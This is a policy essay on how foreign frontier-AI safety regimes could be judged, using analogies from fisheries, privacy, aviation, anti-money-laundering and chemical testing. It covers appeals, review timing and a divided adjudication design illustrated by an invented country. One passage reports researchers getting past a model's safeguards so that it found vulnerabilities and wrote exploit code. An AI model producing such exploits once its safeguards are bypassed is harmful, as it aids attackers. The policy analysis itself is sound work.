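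Another group challenged that finding and won. In *Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2025), the court criticised a "cursory seven-page document" that did not connect the evidence to its conclusions. For example, New Zealand had answered "no" when asked whether it had an overarching rule aimed at reducing accidental deaths to almost zero, and officials had approved the fisheries without addressing that answer. They had also considered only Māui dolphins, although the fisheries caught other dolphins, whales and seals. The court set the finding aside but did not order a ban.

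The agency's March 2026 decision on New Zealand was 67 pages long. In July the US Court of International Trade refused to suspend it because the group had not shown that it was likely to win. The group acknowledged that New Zealand had not changed its rules on Māui dolphins since 2020. The lawsuits had forced officials to explain their decisions much better, but it is less clear that the litigation had made the dolphins safer.

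American judges normally ask whether officials considered the relevant evidence and explained their decision rationally, rather than deciding for themselves whether a foreign regime is good enough. This is probably as much as a judge could do with evidence about frontier models, but a long, careful decision could pass the test and still be wrong.

A new finding can also make a lawsuit over the previous one pointless. The group in the New Zealand case argued that its opponents were relying on a cycle in which each new finding ended the challenge to the last. An adjudicator of AI safety regimes that updated its findings every few months could escape review in the same way without intending to. The law could prevent this by letting a court continue hearing a case if the new finding repeated the disputed reasoning.

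Showing harm is another obstacle. The judge accepted that an American ban could affect fishing in New Zealand, partly because New Zealand's government had linked the earlier ban to lower exports. But a person who fears that a foreign AI model might someday cause a disaster would struggle to show the concrete and imminent injury that American federal courts require. Other countries could give recognised safety organisations a right to sue. Domestic developers could more easily show that they were losing business to a rival with lower safety costs, and they might expose a regime that had been wrongly accepted, even if they only wanted to keep the rival out.

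Lawsuits can also force a government to begin making findings. The American import rules for marine mammals date from 1972, but officials first applied them to all exporting countries in 2025, after environmental groups sued and obtained a settlement with deadlines. A safety group could bring a similar case if an AI law required comparability findings and the government never made them.

### Can a refused government sue?

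In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided in Venezuela v Council that a state outside the EU could challenge EU sanctions affecting it. The EU had restricted exports to Venezuela of equipment that the Venezuelan government might use for repression. The court held that a foreign state counts as a legal person with the right to ask for an EU measure to be annulled, and that the restrictions directly concerned Venezuela. Venezuela later lost the case on its merits.

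A government whose AI regime the EU had formally refused could probably use the same argument. But an importing state can also exclude a country by doing nothing. The Commission let Switzerland's stock exchange approval expire in 2019 without adopting a refusal that a court could annul. An AI law could address this by requiring a reasoned decision by a fixed date on new applications and before an approval expires.

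### Appeals from an international body

A club would have to write appeal rights into its founding agreement. One model is the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. If two member states disagree about the treaty and cannot settle it themselves, either can ask ICAO's Council of member governments to decide. Neither side may vote. The loser has 60 days to appeal to the International Court of Justice or an arbitration tribunal.

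An appeal normally suspends a decision by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. But a ruling on whether an airline is complying with the Chicago Convention stays in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. An AI club could similarly let a country keep its existing access during most appeals, while urgent safety decisions take effect immediately.

This procedure can be slow. Qatar went to the Council in 2017 after several neighbours closed their airspace to its aircraft. By July 2020 the International Court of Justice had settled only that the Council could hear the case, and a political agreement ended the dispute six months later. The Convention deals with disputes between members and gives no obvious right to appeal against a bad audit score. A refused country would usually be outside an AI club, so the club would have to open its tribunal to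 non-members, and preferably to companies too.

A developer could rarely sue the secretariat in a national court, because international organisations generally have immunity. It might instead sue a member government that enforced the verdict. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, used this approach after the UN Security Council listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence. In 2009 the UN created an independent ombudsperson for people on the list. If an AI club had no fair appeal process of its own, national courts might review its verdicts case by case and reach different conclusions.

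Peer review offers less recourse. A country can contest a draft FATF rating, but no court can remove that country from the grey list, partly because FATF has no founding treaty that a court could enforce.

No court hears appeals against the findings of AI safety institutes either. A critical test result is not normally a legal decision, even if it ruins a product launch. If a ministry closed the market because of the result, a developer could challenge the ministry's decision in court, but judges would probably be reluctant to question the test. A second test by a different team would usually be more useful.

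The importing state therefore offers the best existing appeal rights, at least where its courts are independent:

| | Who can challenge | Before whom | On what grounds | Market access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Importing state** | Companies, foreign governments and sometimes members of the public | Its own courts, or the WTO for governments | Unlawful or badly reasoned decisions; discrimination at the WTO | The verdict usually applies unless a court or settlement suspends it |
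| **Club secretariat** | Whoever the founding agreement allows | A tribunal that the agreement names | Breach of the club's rules or procedures | The agreement can keep access open or closed |
| **Peer review** | The reviewed state | The reviewing group | Factual mistakes and inconsistent ratings in the draft | The listing stays until the group removes it |
| **AI safety institutes** | Nobody has a general right | No court, though another institute could repeat the test | Technical mistakes | The government using the result decides |

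### Delay and secret evidence

Stronger appeal rights would make an adjudicator more careful but would also give the losing side ways to delay. If every appeal suspended a refusal, a developer could keep selling a dangerous model until the final ruling. If refusals always stayed in force during an appeal, a mistaken one could ruin a small company before it won its case.

A sensible compromise would depend on whether the country already had approval. A first-time applicant could remain outside during its appeal, because it would lose no existing business. A country losing its approval could keep its access for a short, fixed period, unless the adjudicator had evidence of serious and immediate danger. An independent judge should be able to check that evidence within days, since the adjudicator could otherwise call every case an emergency.

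The evidence may be dangerous to disclose. Suppose testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the home regulator had ignored the same result. The refused country would need enough detail to reply, but publishing the full test could help terrorists. A developer that saw the exact questions could also train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

In some British national security cases, a government law officer appoints special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers. They see the secret evidence and argue for the party who is not allowed to see it, though they generally cannot discuss it with that party. In AI cases, they would need help from independent engineers. A foreign government might still distrust a lawyer its opponent had cleared, so a club could keep an international list of advocates and experts acceptable to both sides.

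The adjudicator could also describe the dangerous ability and how it was tested without revealing the exact questions. The home regulator could then run its own version of the test, and a neutral team could repeat it if the results differed. This would work less well for a safety group challenging an approval, because neither the developer nor its government would want to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. The group would have to rely on published reasons and on judges allowed to see the unpublished material.

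## Can a verdict keep pace with frontier AI?

An appeal can add years to a dispute, but even an undisputed finding takes a long time to reach and then usually stands for years before anyone reviews it. These delays are separate problems, since a body may be slow to reach its first verdict but quick to reach the next, or the reverse.

### How long existing procedures take

| | Time to a first verdict | Time before the next scheduled look |
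|---|---|---|
| **EU privacy finding, Japan** | 24 months | 50 months to the first review report |
| **EU privacy finding, South Korea** | 59 months | 55 months to the first review report |
| **EU privacy finding, Brazil** | Under 5 months, not counting earlier talks | Review due after 4 years |
| **US fisheries findings** | About 9 years from the rule to the first full set | 4 years, with a progress report every 2 |
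| **FATF evaluation** | Up to about 18 months | About 6 years in the current round |
| **ICAO audit** | 1 to 2 weeks in the country, plus months of preparation and reporting | No fixed interval |
| **WTO shrimp dispute** | 24 months, including the appeal | None |

The EU announced its talks with Japan and South Korea in the same January 2017 policy paper. The talks with Japan ended in July 2018 (European Sources Online, *Decision on the adequate protection of personal data by Japan*), and the formal procedure ran from September 2018 to 23 January 2019 (WiredGov, *EC adopts adequacy decision on Japan*, 2019).

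South Korea took much longer because it changed its law during the process. According to the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Commissioner Reynders and Yoon Jong In*, a reform that strengthened the country's privacy regulator took effect in August 2020, and the talks ended the following March. The decision came in December 2021, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Joint Press Statement* (2021).

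Brazil's formal stage ran from 5 September 2025 to 26 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*. European privacy regulators said Brazilian law was already close to the EU's, according to Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026), and this closeness probably helped. Kenya's talks began in May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya and European Union launched first Adequacy Dialogue on the African continent*, and ended only in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026). Kenya's formal stage is still to come.

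Talks and legal reform took up most of the time in the Japanese and Korean cases, and an adjudicator can't shorten these much by hiring more staff. Few countries have binding rules on frontier AI, so a typical applicant to an AI club would look more like South Korea than Brazil.

NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, published its rule in August 2016 and gave exporting countries five years to prepare, a period it then extended three times. A court settlement brought the agency's deadline forward from 30 November to 1 September 2025, according to its *MMPA Comparability Findings Decision Memo* (2025). Once the agency had a method and a file on each country, it worked much faster. It cleared three countries it had refused within eleven weeks of letting them reapply, and took just over six months to reconsider the swimming crab fisheries after the court's order. Much of the nine years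 was therefore spent setting up the process, which an adjudicator of AI regimes would also have to do, though preferably only once.

In its last round, FATF normally gave badly rated countries a year to improve after the 18-month evaluation, so grey-listing came roughly two and a half years after the evaluation began. A WTO case also adds time after the disputed decision. WTO rules set a general target of 12 months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of a ruling on appeal, and the shrimp case took 24 months from the first request for consultations.

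### How far models move in the meantime

In July 2025, the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. If an adjudicator had opened talks in July 2025 and taken as long as the Japanese decision took, its verdict would still have been ten months away when GPT-6 Astra got that score.

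Progress has also accelerated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. If the new rate lasted, loss would fall as much in a four-year review interval as in about 28 years at the old rate. It probably can't last that long, because loss cannot fall below zero. A fall in loss also does not correspond neatly to a gain in any particular ability. But a review interval set at the end of 2025 from the previous four years' trend would have been far too long.

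*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a third measure, which is how efficiently models use computing power when they choose experiments in AI research. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If a relevant capability doubles every *d* months and a verdict is *t* months old, the capability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) since the verdict. The table gives this factor for the three-month doubling time and two slower ones.

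| Capability doubles every | Verdict 6 months old | Verdict 24 months old | Verdict 72 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 4 times | 256 times | About 17 million times |
| **6 months** | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| **12 months** | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |

Six months is about how long the crab reconsideration took, 24 months is the time from the start of the Japanese talks to the decision, and 72 months is the gap between FATF evaluations. The figure of 17 million extends a trend in one narrow skill that had lasted less than a year when Jaffe and Sherburn reported it, so it is not a forecast. The slower rows are more useful for planning, but even at those rates a six-year-old verdict would concern models that hardly resemble the ones on sale.

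A club can also use the formula to set a review date. If it wanted to review a verdict before a capability had grown eightfold, it would have to do so within three doublings, which is 18 months if the capability doubles every six months. The review period should start when the adjudicator stops collecting evidence, because a verdict based on year-old evidence is already a year out of date when it is published.

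### Why a regime may age more slowly than its models

The formula measures models, but a regime can stay adequate through many generations of models if its duties grow with their capabilities. A law that requires developers to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and to withhold it until the safeguards are strong enough, covers even abilities nobody has thought of yet. A law that lists five tests, or applies only above a fixed amount of training compute, may be just as strict on the day of the verdict but miss the most dangerous models two years later.

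An adjudicator should therefore ask how the foreign law would handle a model with an ability the legislators had not foreseen. A good answer would justify a longer interval before the next review. But the regulator's capacity also has to grow, because a team that can properly examine three models a year will fall behind if developers release ten, whatever the law requires.

Growth in capability is also a poor guide to growth in danger. A model can become much better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous, while a small improvement in biology might let an amateur make a weapon.

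A regime can also change while the models stay the same. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release review and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models.

### Expiry dates and provisional access

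An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants the approval to continue, but the adjudicator may not be ready when the date arrives. The EU's 2021 findings on the United Kingdom were due to lapse in June 2025, while the Commission was still assessing Britain's new data law. The Commission extended them for six months, according to CADE's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions*. This was reasonable, since British and European companies should not suffer for the Commission's timetable. But the findings it adopted that December run until 27 December 2031, according to EU Reporter's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). Their six-year term is two years longer than the original one.

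Approvals that expire after 12 to 18 months would better match the pace of frontier AI, but renewing them would take a lot of staff time. If a club approved twenty countries for a year at a time and each review took six months, its staff would be working on about ten reviews at any moment. Short approvals also give an adjudicator more chances to bargain, as Switzerland discovered. A club could allow one extension of a few months, and only when the club itself had caused the delay.

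Provisional recognition lets a country trade while it waits for a verdict. Under the American fisheries programme, nearly every fishery kept its access during the preparation period. The delay gave poorer countries time to set up monitoring, as intended. But three extensions prolonged provisional access until the end of 2025, and for most fisheries it had the same effect as approval, though no one had made a finding.

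The risk would be greater with AI, because customers who had come to depend on a provisional supplier would lobby to keep it if it were later refused. An AI club could limit provisional access to models less capable than those already on its market, and have that access expire on a fixed date. These limits would help applicants with modest models but do little for a country whose companies were ahead of everyone else's, which is probably the right outcome.

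### Watching between reviews

The American fisheries agency gets a progress report from each country every two years between scheduled reviews, and can end a finding at any time if its basis no longer applies, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions*. The European Commission must also keep watch between reviews, but it publishes its reviews slowly. It planned a first joint review of Japan after two years, as EU Reporter noted, but the report appeared in April 2023, more than four years after the decision, according to the dates in the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*. South Korea's first review ended in July 2026. The European Commission (2026) found that Korean and EU law had moved closer together, but recommended stronger safeguards on enforcement and on transfers to other countries.

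Delay seems to have done little harm in those cases. Privacy law changes slowly, and both countries were moving towards the EU's standards. An adjudicator of AI regimes couldn't count on either. It would need notice within days of a new law, a serious incident, a major release or the departure of a regulator's testing team. Collecting these notices is easy, but someone has to read them, and most would come from the government under review, which would want to keep its approval. A monitoring duty also achieves little unless the adjudicator has to respond, for example by stating within 30 days of a major change whether the finding still holds.

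Reopening a finding when models cross a capability threshold would tie reviews to technical progress instead of the calendar. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models contains a similar idea. A finding might cover a country's models until one could carry out a cyberattack on a company network unaided. It would then lapse for models above that level until the adjudicator had checked how the regulator dealt with them. If progress stalled, no review would be needed.

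The hard part is choosing the threshold. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated in September, so a club that had tied its reviews to that benchmark in 2025 would already need a new one. Developers would also have a reason to report scores just below the threshold. Secrecy could make matters worse. Under the American order of 2 June, national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A foreign adjudicator might not learn whether a model is "covered", since even its developer, as Reddy points out, can find out only by entering the process.

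### The American order of June 2026

Reviews that take months are too slow to help if a model turns out to be dangerous this week. The June restriction on Anthropic's models was an export measure, not a comparability finding, but it shows how quickly one state can act and what it may lose by acting alone.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

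According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

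If Anthropic is right that the method revealed nothing new, the order resembles a false refusal, corrected far faster than any in the fisheries or privacy cases. But Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as minor, and the government may have had other reasons for the order. Nayyar (2026), in *It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma*, mentions press reports that officials also objected to Anthropic giving access to Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with links to China.

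Nayyar writes that the US government did not consult its NATO allies or its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It lost information as well as goodwill as a result. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release and could have given an informed second opinion.

The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, and promised more money for France's own AI industry. He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening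 access*. The European Commission's president praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. But Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the "kill switch" had shown tech sovereignty "was never abstract".

An importing state that suspended a foreign regime's approval overnight could expect similar anger from the other side, and its own businesses would lose a supplier without warning. It could limit the damage by suspending approval for one model instead of the whole country, much as the American order left Anthropic's other models available. A club could also require the suspending state to tell the other members its reasons within a day, and let the suspension lapse after 30 days unless the adjudicator confirmed it.

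A shared scale of severity would make such decisions less arbitrary. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting one for methods of bypassing safeguards. It would rate methods by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily an attacker could use them and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the June method would have scored low on added ability because weaker models could match the results. Companies shouldn't be the only ones to write a scale that determines when governments may act against them, but added ability is the right criterion to consider before closing a market.

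### Which candidate is fastest?

Peer review is probably the slowest of the four at every stage, because each verdict needs a team from several governments and a meeting of the whole group. A country that fixes a problem just after one of FATF's list updates may wait four months for the next. A group could let its chair suspend an approval between meetings, but governments that chose peer review to keep control might not agree to this.

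A secretariat would take years to create, and its first verdicts would be slow. After that it could be the best at keeping findings up to date, because the same staff would follow the same countries and no new team would be needed each time. In an emergency, its speed would depend on whether the director could act without the board's approval. If it needed a vote of governments, it would lose most of this advantage.

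AI safety institutes can examine a single model quickly. CAISI tested two versions of Fable's safeguards within the 18 days, and the executive order of 2 June allows the government up to 30 days with an unreleased model. Institutes take longer to agree with one another, and the Network took 20 months from its founding to complete its first guidance document. Most institutes also cannot suspend anything, so even a result reached in a week may have to wait for a minister to act.

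The importing state is the fastest judge in an emergency, since it can act within days and reverse itself within weeks, but its ordinary verdicts can take years. The EU needed almost five years to judge South Korea, and the United States took nine to judge the world's fisheries, although neither needed anyone else's consent. A state can work much faster when it wants to, but its own companies and foreign partners may press it to wait, and it has little reason to refuse them without a legal deadline.

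## Can the work be divided among several bodies?

An importing state could work faster if somebody else had already written the standard and inspected the foreign regulator. It would then only have to give the verdict and impose the consequence, and it could share even those tasks. Governments already divide the work in aviation, finance and chemicals:

| | Aviation safety | Money laundering | Chemical test data |
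|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | ICAO | FATF, with EU additions | OECD |
| **Facts** | ICAO's auditors and American inspectors | FATF's assessors and the European Commission | National inspectors, whose work foreign inspectors check |
| **Verdict** | The US aviation regulator | FATF for its own lists, the Commission for the EU's | An OECD group of national monitoring authorities |
| **Consequence** | The United States limits flights | EU banks make extra checks | Governments accept the laboratories' data |

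### American ratings of foreign aviation regulators

The FAA rates its foreign counterparts against ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, it assesses the country's oversight, not each airline, and looks for the same eight elements as ICAO's own audits. Its inspectors normally visit the country, but a 2013 FAA notice, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*, lets the agency use other reliable sources to supplement or replace its own assessment.

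A country in Category 1 meets ICAO's standards. Its airlines can seek permission to fly to the United States or to code-share, which means letting American airlines sell seats on their flights under the American airline's name. A country in Category 2 does not meet the standards. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, one serious deficiency is enough, such as missing laws or a lack of qualified staff. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States can continue under closer surveillance but can't expand. The country's other airlines can't start flying there unless they hire aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline.

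The FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Its review, which ran from October 2020 to February 2021, had found about two dozen problems, of which Mexico had resolved only four (Shepardson, Rucinski and Torres, 2021, *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*). Mexico's president insisted that the country complied with the rules, and Mexican officials argued their case in a call three days before the announcement. The FAA stressed that it had applied ICAO's minimum standards, not American regulations (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). That made it harder to accuse the United States of imposing its own law, although an American agency still decided whether Mexico met the international standards.

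After the downgrade, American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico while their Mexican competitors could not. Aeromexico's shares fell nearly 10 percent that day, and an aviation consultant told Shepardson and colleagues that "U.S. carriers win big time". This doesn't prove that the FAA was biased, and the downgrade inconvenienced Delta, which had to reissue tickets for flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. But when a refusal benefits companies from the rating agency's own country, the agency would be easier to trust if somebody else had gathered the facts.

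Mexico's deputy transport minister hoped to regain Category 1 in under three months, because an earlier downgrade, in 2010, had lasted about four. It took almost 28 months. American experts visited several times to help before the FAA restored the rating on 14 September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

While Mexico was in Category 2, the FAA revised its procedure in the Federal Register (2022). It now analyses the risk from every country on its list at least once a year, and it counts bad ICAO audit findings as a warning sign. It can raise concerns informally first, but once it notifies a country of a reassessment, it freezes that country's services to the United States at current levels, so the government gains little by stalling. When the reassessment ends, both sides sign a record of each problem and whether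 the country has fixed it. A downgraded country also receives a plan for correcting the problems that remain.

The FAA cites its results as evidence that the programme works. Two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1. Some of that improvement may be because the FAA has, since 2013, removed countries from its list that have no flights to the United States and little contact with the agency.

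A freeze would usually suit AI better than an immediate ban, because hospitals and banks could keep using a country's existing models while its newer, more capable ones were held back pending a better rating. A freeze would not help if the dangerous model were already on the market.

### The EU's money-laundering list

The EU keeps its own list of countries whose weak controls on money laundering threaten its financial system, and its banks must make extra checks on transactions involving them. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2020), the Commission will in principle list any country that FATF lists. When FATF removes a country, the Commission checks separately whether FATF's reasons are good enough for the EU.

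The exceptions to the EU list favour the Union's members and close partners. The European Commission does not automatically list candidate countries or members of the European Economic Area, such as Norway. The list covers only countries outside the Union, so FATF could grey-list Bulgaria, an EU member, without any effect on the EU list. An AI club that exempted its own members in this way would struggle to convince outsiders that it applied one standard to everyone.

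In February 2019 the Commission proposed a money-laundering blacklist of 23 countries and territories, 12 from FATF's lists and 11 of its own choosing, according to EUbusiness. The additions included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. Steptoe's *European Commission Adds US Territories to Dirty Money List* reported that the US Treasury complained of a "flawed process". In March the member governments unanimously rejected the list. The Council of the EU (2019) objected that the process was not transparent and did not respect the countries' right to be heard. Wahl's (2019) *Council Opposes Commission's AML Blacklisting of Third Countries* attributed the rejection to governments' fear of pressure from important trading partners. Both explanations may be true. The Commission's revised method answered the fairness complaint by giving countries outside FATF's lists up to 12 months to carry out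 promised reforms before it listed them.

The veto also blocked the removals in the same draft. The Commission had wanted to take Vanuatu off the EU list because FATF, according to its *Vanuatu* page, had stopped monitoring the country in June 2018. Vanuatu was still on the list in January 2026, seven and a half years later, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. So was Trinidad and Tobago, which InSight Crime reported had left FATF's monitoring in February 2020.

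A similar problem arose over the United Arab Emirates (UAE). FATF removed the UAE from its grey list in February 2024, and in March the Commission proposed removing it from the EU's list too. The European Parliament objected by 490 votes to 64, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*. Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2024) cited evidence that the UAE, Gibraltar and Panama had done too little to stop Russia from evading sanctions, or had even helped. This concern was relevant because sanctions evasion can involve money laundering. But the resolution also mentioned that the EU and Britain had not finished a treaty on Gibraltar, which was no better a reason than the treaty dispute behind the Swiss stock exchange case.

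Parliament could only accept or reject the whole package, so its rejection also kept Barbados and Uganda on the list, although the resolution contained no complaint about either. It also stopped the Commission from adding Kenya and Namibia, which FATF had put on its own list in February 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Commission tried again in June 2025, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not reject update of list of high-risk countries* reported that four motions to stop it failed. The changes took effect that August. By then, the EU had spent more than 17 months restricting countries that FATF had cleared, while imposing no restrictions on two that FATF had listed.

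The EU can also be stricter than FATF when politics prevents FATF's members from agreeing. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but never listed it, because countries close to Russia blocked the attempt, according to OSW's *Russia added to the EU's 'blacklist' of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025). The EU listed Russia anyway, and had to create a new category for countries whose FATF membership was suspended. Political pressure had prompted the review, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2025) cites specific weaknesses in the independence of Russia's financial intelligence unit, information about who owns companies, and rules on crypto-assets.

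*Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC* (Prickett, 2026) reported in November 2026 that FATF had removed those four countries from its grey list. Bulgaria needs nothing more from the EU. The other three were on the EU list in January, and FATF's decision does not remove them from it.

### Sharing chemical tests without sharing decisions

Many countries require chemical companies to test new products for toxicity before selling them. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, a 1981 decision of the OECD's council, governments must accept safety tests from another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines describe how to run a test, such as one measuring a chemical's effects on rats. The principles cover how the laboratory plans the study, keeps records and stores samples, so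 that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened. They grew out of scandals in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated results.

Each country has a monitoring authority that inspects its own laboratories and audits individual studies. Inspectors from other countries examine that authority about once every ten years. They study its procedures, watch its staff inspect a laboratory, and report to an OECD working party of national authorities. A government that doubts a foreign study can ask the authority in the laboratory's country to audit the study. Countries outside the OECD can join after a similar evaluation, as India and South Africa have.

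Governments agree to accept the data but not one another's conclusions, so one regulator can approve a pesticide and another can reject it after reading the same study. This limited commitment is probably why the system has lasted for more than forty years. The system also spares laboratory animals, and the OECD estimated in 2019 that it saves about €309 million a year net.

An AI club could adopt the OECD's rule for chemical test results before its members trusted each other's regulators. If Japan's institute had tested a model in an agreed way, Canada would accept the result without repeating the test, but would still decide for itself what risk to tolerate. However, a developer can change a model or connect it to new tools after the test, whereas a chemical stays the same. The OECD could also base its rules on established toxicology methods, while many tests of AI agents are still too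 unreliable for governments to promise to accept the results. Ten years between inspections would also be far too long for AI.

### An invented example

Caldria is an invented, mid-sized country. Its law requires developers to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities and lets the regulator delay a release. It doesn't require outside audits, but developers must pay for any serious harm their models cause, even if nobody was careless. The regulator has 30 staff, six of whom can test models. One Caldrian developer sells a model a few months behind the best in the world.

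Caldria's weak point would be common. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, studied public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. An adjudicator therefore needs to find out what Caldria's six engineers actually do.

Suppose there are two possible Caldrias with the same law, budget and number of staff. In the sound one, the engineers repeat a sample of the developer's tests, and once delayed a release after finding a mistake. In the hollow one, they read the developer's reports and file them. A good adjudicator would accept sound Caldria and refuse hollow Caldria.

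An importing state with a competing developer and an audit requirement would probably refuse both sound and hollow Caldria, because neither has audits. Refusing sound Caldria would be a false refusal. A state whose hospitals already used the Caldrian model would be tempted to accept both, and accepting hollow Caldria would be a false acceptance. Applications would also take up much of the regulator's time. If each one occupied two officials for three months, applying to twenty states would take ten person-years, a third of the regulator's annual staff time.

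**A club secretariat** would need only one application. Its auditors would confirm that the regulator had legal powers, trained engineers and a file on every model. But if Caldria kept them from seeing the developer's test results, they might not notice that nobody had checked the files, and would wrongly accept a hollow regime. They could also wrongly refuse a sound regime if the club's standard required licences and they applied it literally.

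**Peer reviewers** who had worked as regulators would be more likely to spot the problem in an interview. They might ask when the agency last disagreed with the developer and get no convincing answer. But an ally that wanted access to the Caldrian model could press the group to soften the report. In sound Caldria, the group might mark the country down if an official admitted that six engineers were too few.

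**AI safety institutes** would test the model thoroughly. If the developer were careful, the model would do well in both Caldrias, and the institutes would wrongly accept the hollow regime. If testers broke through the safeguards, the institutes might refuse both regimes, even though the sound regulator was already making the developer fix the weakness.

A divided design would use each body for the task it does best. Two institutes from countries without a competing developer would repeat ten tests chosen from the regulator's files. They would also hand its engineers a developer's report with errors planted in it. The institutes would publish what they found, apart from dangerous details, and make no recommendation. A peer panel of officials from several countries would then rate the regime, after examining the law and the enforcement record for itself. Importing states would choose the consequence,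 but only within limits that the club had agreed in advance:

| Panel's rating | What an importing state must do | What it may choose to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate** | Admit Caldrian models on easy terms | Suspend a model for up to 30 days in an emergency |
| **Partly adequate** | Keep admitting the models already on sale | Require extra tests for more capable models, or make them wait |
| **Inadequate** | Withhold easy terms | Let the developer qualify by following the importing state's own rules |

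An independent panel of judges and engineers would hear appeals within 60 days. Caldria could challenge a factual mistake, a rating given without reasons or a consequence outside the limits. Safety groups and other members could challenge an approval.

Hollow Caldria would probably fail, because engineers who only file reports would struggle to find the planted errors. Sound Caldria would probably pass, and its lack of audits would matter less because the panel could see that the regulator checked developers in another way.

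The design could still go wrong. If the developer refused access to its newest model, the institutes could test only the older one. Hollow Caldria might hire consultants for the exercise and dismiss them afterwards. If the club's standard did not cover models that a developer used only inside the company, every body would miss the same danger. Sound Caldria could also be wrongly refused, for example if two of its six engineers left for the developer just before the review.

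Dividing the work reduces errors only if the bodies don't all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the institutes and the panel would each miss 30 percent of hollow regimes and wrongly object to 10 percent of sound ones, and that an objection from either led to a refusal. If their mistakes were independent, the system would accept only 9 percent of hollow regimes (0.3 × 0.3) but refuse 19 percent of sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the panel merely repeated the institutes' findings, the error rates would stay at 30 and 10 percent, and the second body would only add expense. The panel should therefore do some investigating of its own. An appeal that corrected half of the false refusals would cut them from 19 percent to about 10, but it would be worthwhile only if it didn't also let too many hollow regimes through.

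### Who is responsible when it fails?

If Caldria's hollow regime passed and its model then caused a disaster, each body could blame another. The institutes could say they had only reported test results, the panel could say it had relied on the institutes, and the importing state could say it had followed the panel's rating. The EU's experience suggests this danger is real. In 2024 Barbados stayed on the EU's money-laundering list after FATF had cleared it because Parliament was unhappy about other countries, though nobody argued that Barbados itself should stay on the list.

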